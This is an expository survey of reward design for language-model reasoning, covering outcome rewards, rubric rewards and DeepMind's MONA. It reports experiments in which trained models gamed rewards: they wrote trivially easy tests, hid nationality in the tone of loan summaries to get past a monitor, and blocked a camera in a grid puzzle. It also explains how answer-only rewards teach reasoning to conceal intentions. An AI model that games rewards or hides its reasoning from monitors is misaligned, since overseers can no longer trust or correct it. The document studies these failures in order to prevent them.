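In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted the flaws in a 4-billion-parameter model's solutions that had correct final answers. Some solutions divided by a quantity without checking that it wasn't zero, or generalized from a few cases. In a "miracle step", the model wrote down the right result without deriving it, sometimes after several failed attempts. When the model had to answer without reasoning, its top 64 guesses included the right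 answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other flaws. The model may therefore have partly memorized the answers it reached through miracle steps.

### Whether outcome training removes the flaws

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that outcome rewards favor sound reasoning without checking it. Suppose a fraction $p$ of responses reason soundly. Sound responses reach the right answer with probability $\alpha$ and flawed ones with probability $\beta$. The average reward is $p\alpha+(1-p)\beta$, so before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the average advantages are

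$$\text{sound: }(1-p)(\alpha-\beta),\qquad \text{flawed: }-p(\alpha-\beta)$$

If sound reasoning succeeds more often, training makes it more likely. But this treats all flawed reasoning as one group, and a particular shortcut can do much better than the rest. In this invented example, the average success rate is 40%:

| Approach | Share of attempts | Success rate | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
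| Careful derivation | 50% | 60% | +0.2 |
| Remembered answer with made-up steps | 10% | 80% | +0.4 |
| Guess | 40% | 5% | −0.35 |

Flawed attempts succeed only 20% of the time overall, so the assumption holds and training favors sound reasoning at first, although the remembered answer has the largest advantage. Once the guesses disappear, flawed attempts succeed 80% of the time, and training favors them over careful derivation. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training can reinforce wrong reasoning that happens to produce right answers.

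Studies differ on which effect is stronger. When Ding and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on outcomes, its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its correct solutions that were flawed stayed near 30%. Wen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B and found that the share of correct solutions that were sound rose slowly throughout training, though many solutions were still flawed on problems the model almost always got right. The two studies used different models and judges. The mix of problems could also hide an improvement, because flaws are most common on problems that a model rarely solves, and training keeps adding such problems to the ones it sometimes gets right.

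On some problems, the reasoning hardly improves. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (Chen, He and Zhao, 2026) studied problems that three small models initially solved less than 10% of the time. Between 17% and 30% of these stayed below 10% even though the model sometimes answered them correctly during training. In one solution, the model calculated an irrelevant area of 256, multiplied it by an unjustified 1/8 and arrived at the correct volume, 32. Supplying more correct responses didn't help. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the model's internal representations, so better credit assignment might not help either.

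Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, examined the internal activations of a 1-billion-parameter model at 13 checkpoints during outcome training. Simple classifiers could detect inserted arithmetic errors from these activations about equally well at every checkpoint. The activations changed noticeably only at the final answer. But accuracy rose by only 3.3 points, so there may have been little internal change to find.

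### Penalizing flawed solutions

FAPO gives a sound solution a reward of 1, a flawed solution that reaches the right answer 0, and a wrong answer −1. With a group baseline, the flawed solution has a positive advantage while wrong answers outnumber sound solutions, and a negative one once sound solutions outnumber wrong answers. On hard problems, training therefore reinforces right answers at first even when the reasoning is flawed. Ding and colleagues report that this reward scheme lowered the share of flawed solutions and raised scores on AIME and GPQA Diamond.

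Mang and colleagues instead replaced the outcome reward with a score for the whole solution, based on criteria written for each problem. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the solutions became more detailed. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the criteria, scored the reward model's training examples and judged the final results, so some of the gain could reflect Gemini's standards. A comparison with human labels showed no such bias.

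### How far back credit travels

An agent's early action gets credit for everything it makes possible later. This lets the agent learn to plan, but also to set up a trick in one turn and profit from it in another. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper, propose to stop credit from passing between turns. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA maximize different quantities at turn $i$:

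$$\text{ordinary: }\sum_{j\ge i}\gamma^{\,j-i}r_j,\qquad \text{MONA: }r_i^{I}+r_i^{A}$$

Here $r_i^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r_i^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be, made without seeing what happens next. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that the overseer recognizes as useful.

In GAE terms, MONA sets γ to 0 between turns. Setting λ to 0 wouldn't have the same effect, because the TD error would still include the critic's prediction for the next turn. If the critic had learned that a trick in one turn leads to reward in a later one, that prediction would pass credit back to the trick.

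In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It received one reward for valid, correct tests and another for code that passed them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy, so its reward was high but its code did badly on held-out tests. Training with MONA produced better code but a lower measured reward. Both methods used the same rewards, with ten runs each. The setting is rather artificial, because the team had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

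The second experiment used invented loan applications. The model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten version alone. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality, but nationality perfectly predicted the right decision in the data. With ordinary training, the model scored higher than was possible without using nationality, yet it almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to describe the same finances more favorably for some nationalities. With MONA, changing the nationality didn't affect the decisions.

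The monitor's penalty doesn't seem to have caused the hiding. In one run the team accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the reward for the final decision was still enough to make the model encode nationality in the tone of its summary.

In the third experiment, a grid puzzle, an agent could block a camera and collect a reward twice. Agents with a longer horizon did this, but an agent optimized one move at a time didn't.

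The approval must not depend on actual results. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on how a frozen copy of the model later decided the loan, the model again learned to encode nationality. This requirement rules out many step rewards that researchers use to improve credit assignment. *VinePPO* and *Math-Shepherd* both score a step by whether continuations from it succeed, so a step that sets up a successful trick earns a high reward.

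### What MONA costs

An agent trained with MONA doesn't learn strategies whose value the overseer can't foresee, even good ones. Farquhar and colleagues cite AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a mistake. They also prove that if the approval equals the expected future reward under an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert. It can therefore surpass the people it learns from, but will usually earn less reward than an agent trained the ordinary way.

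The experiments don't show how large this drawback would be in practice. In both language tasks, the reward lost under MONA came from cheating. In January 2025 the team advised against using MONA on the systems of that time, in which developers could usually detect and correct reward gaming.

MONA also does not prevent tricks within a single turn. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected output. Shorter turns leave less room for this, but they also limit what the agent can learn to plan.

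### When a reward on the answer reaches the reasoning

A similar problem arises within one response. Reasoning models usually write their reasoning before the answer. GRPO gives both the same advantage, so a reward computed from the answer alone also trains the reasoning.

Suppose a model sometimes gives answers that break a rule, and a monitor that sees only the answer gives a reward of 0 for a violation and 1 otherwise. Half the time, the model openly discusses breaking the rule in its reasoning, and 40% of those answers pass. When it doesn't discuss it, 80% pass. The average reward is 0.6, so reasoning that discusses breaking the rule gets an average advantage of −0.2, and reasoning that doesn't gets +0.2. Training therefore makes the model less likely to mention its intentions, even though the monitor never sees the reasoning. This makes the reasoning less useful for finding out what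 the model is doing.

A better critic wouldn't prevent this, because these are the true advantages. The developer has to withhold the credit deliberately:

$$\hat A_{\text{reasoning}}=\hat A_{\text{task}},\qquad \hat A_{\text{answer}}=\hat A_{\text{task}}+\hat A_{\text{monitor}}$$

In the loan experiment, MONA similarly kept the reward for the decision from reaching the text written before it. The separation is incomplete within a response because the same parameters produce the reasoning and the answer, so training the model to avoid a subject in its answers may also make it avoid the subject in its reasoning.

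If the answer doesn't depend on the reasoning, the reasoning tokens have a true advantage of zero, and the reward does nothing to maintain their quality. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested for this dependence by cutting the reasoning short at each token and measuring how much the probability of the final answer changed. They also had another model try to answer from the reasoning without the question.

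After Qwen2.5-3B was trained with outcome rewards on 40 puzzle and mathematics tasks, its answers depended less on its written reasoning in 19 of them. In 17 of the 40, another model was less able to work out the answer from that reasoning. Where both measures ended up low, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well, and the written reasoning is weak evidence of how the model found its answer.

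### The case for supervising the process

Process supervision rewards the way a model works instead of the result. The safety argument for it, in the form that fits MONA best, has four premises:

1. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns reward, whether or not the developer intended it.
2. Checking the outcome can't always distinguish a good result from one that only looks good, and this becomes harder as models grow more capable.
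3. An overseer can judge a single step more reliably than a long strategy.
4. If a step's reward depends only on that judgment, a step earns nothing by setting up a later trick.

If all four are true, training mostly reinforces strategies that the overseer understands and approves of. Data efficiency, the subject of *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, is a separate question, because an efficient learner can still learn the wrong strategy.

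The experiments with tests and loans support the first two premises. Whether the third holds depends on the size of the step and the skill of the overseer. The fourth is true of MONA but not of most step rewards, because ordinary reinforcement learning adds later rewards to the credit for earlier steps. In the loan and programming experiments, ordinary training used the same step rewards as MONA and still led to cheating. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that step rewards with ordinary training encourage a process that both looks good and leads to a high-scoring outcome, which can make bad strategies harder to detect.

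Step judges make many mistakes. Ding and colleagues found that several models flagged trivial faults, such as unsimplified fractions. A right answer can also mislead a judge. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) trained a classifier to recognize valid reasoning from a model's internal activations, using cases where the reasoning and the answer were both right or both wrong. When invalid reasoning led to a right answer, the classifier was correct less than half the time. Steps are also easier to judge in mathematics, where they are explicit and errors are fairly clear. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) calls it an open question whether process supervision learned in mathematics will carry over to fields such as medicine and law.

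Better judges can reduce grading errors. Mang and colleagues raised the F1 score (where 1 is perfect) for detecting flawed solutions from 0.38 with a process reward model to 0.69 with criteria for each problem. Even so, 17.6% of the solutions that received full marks were flawed. Random errors, however, matter less than errors a policy can exploit. In the grid puzzle, an agent with very noisy approval could still perform well without cheating, given a suitable horizon.

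A policy can exploit a judge's consistent errors, and MONA doesn't remove the incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step. Farquhar and colleagues argue that deception within one step is usually easier to detect than a plan spread over many steps, and that developers should combine MONA with better oversight. They call this argument pragmatic, and it weakens if a single step can do serious harm.

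Step rewards may also train a model to produce reasoning that merely looks thorough. *A Verifier-Guided Explainable Reasoning Framework* (2026) included a score for depth of reasoning in its reward. That score rose from 50.7% to 72.2%, while answer accuracy fell from 56.6% to 55.9%. When every response in a group has the same answer reward, the other scores determine which response is reinforced.

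One response is to reward reasoning for being useful instead of for looking thorough. Yu and colleagues separately added their measures of dependence and sufficiency to the reward. Rewarding either one generally improved both, and accuracy was similar to that of outcome training. The gains in sufficiency remained when they removed restatements of the question from the reasoning. Training the model to imitate 64 examples of a stronger model's reasoning before reinforcement learning also raised both measures.

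Any reward on the reasoning still creates an incentive for the model to write reasoning that scores well. A developer who wants to monitor the model through its reasoning may therefore prefer not to reward that reasoning directly, even though this leaves some flawed steps uncorrected.
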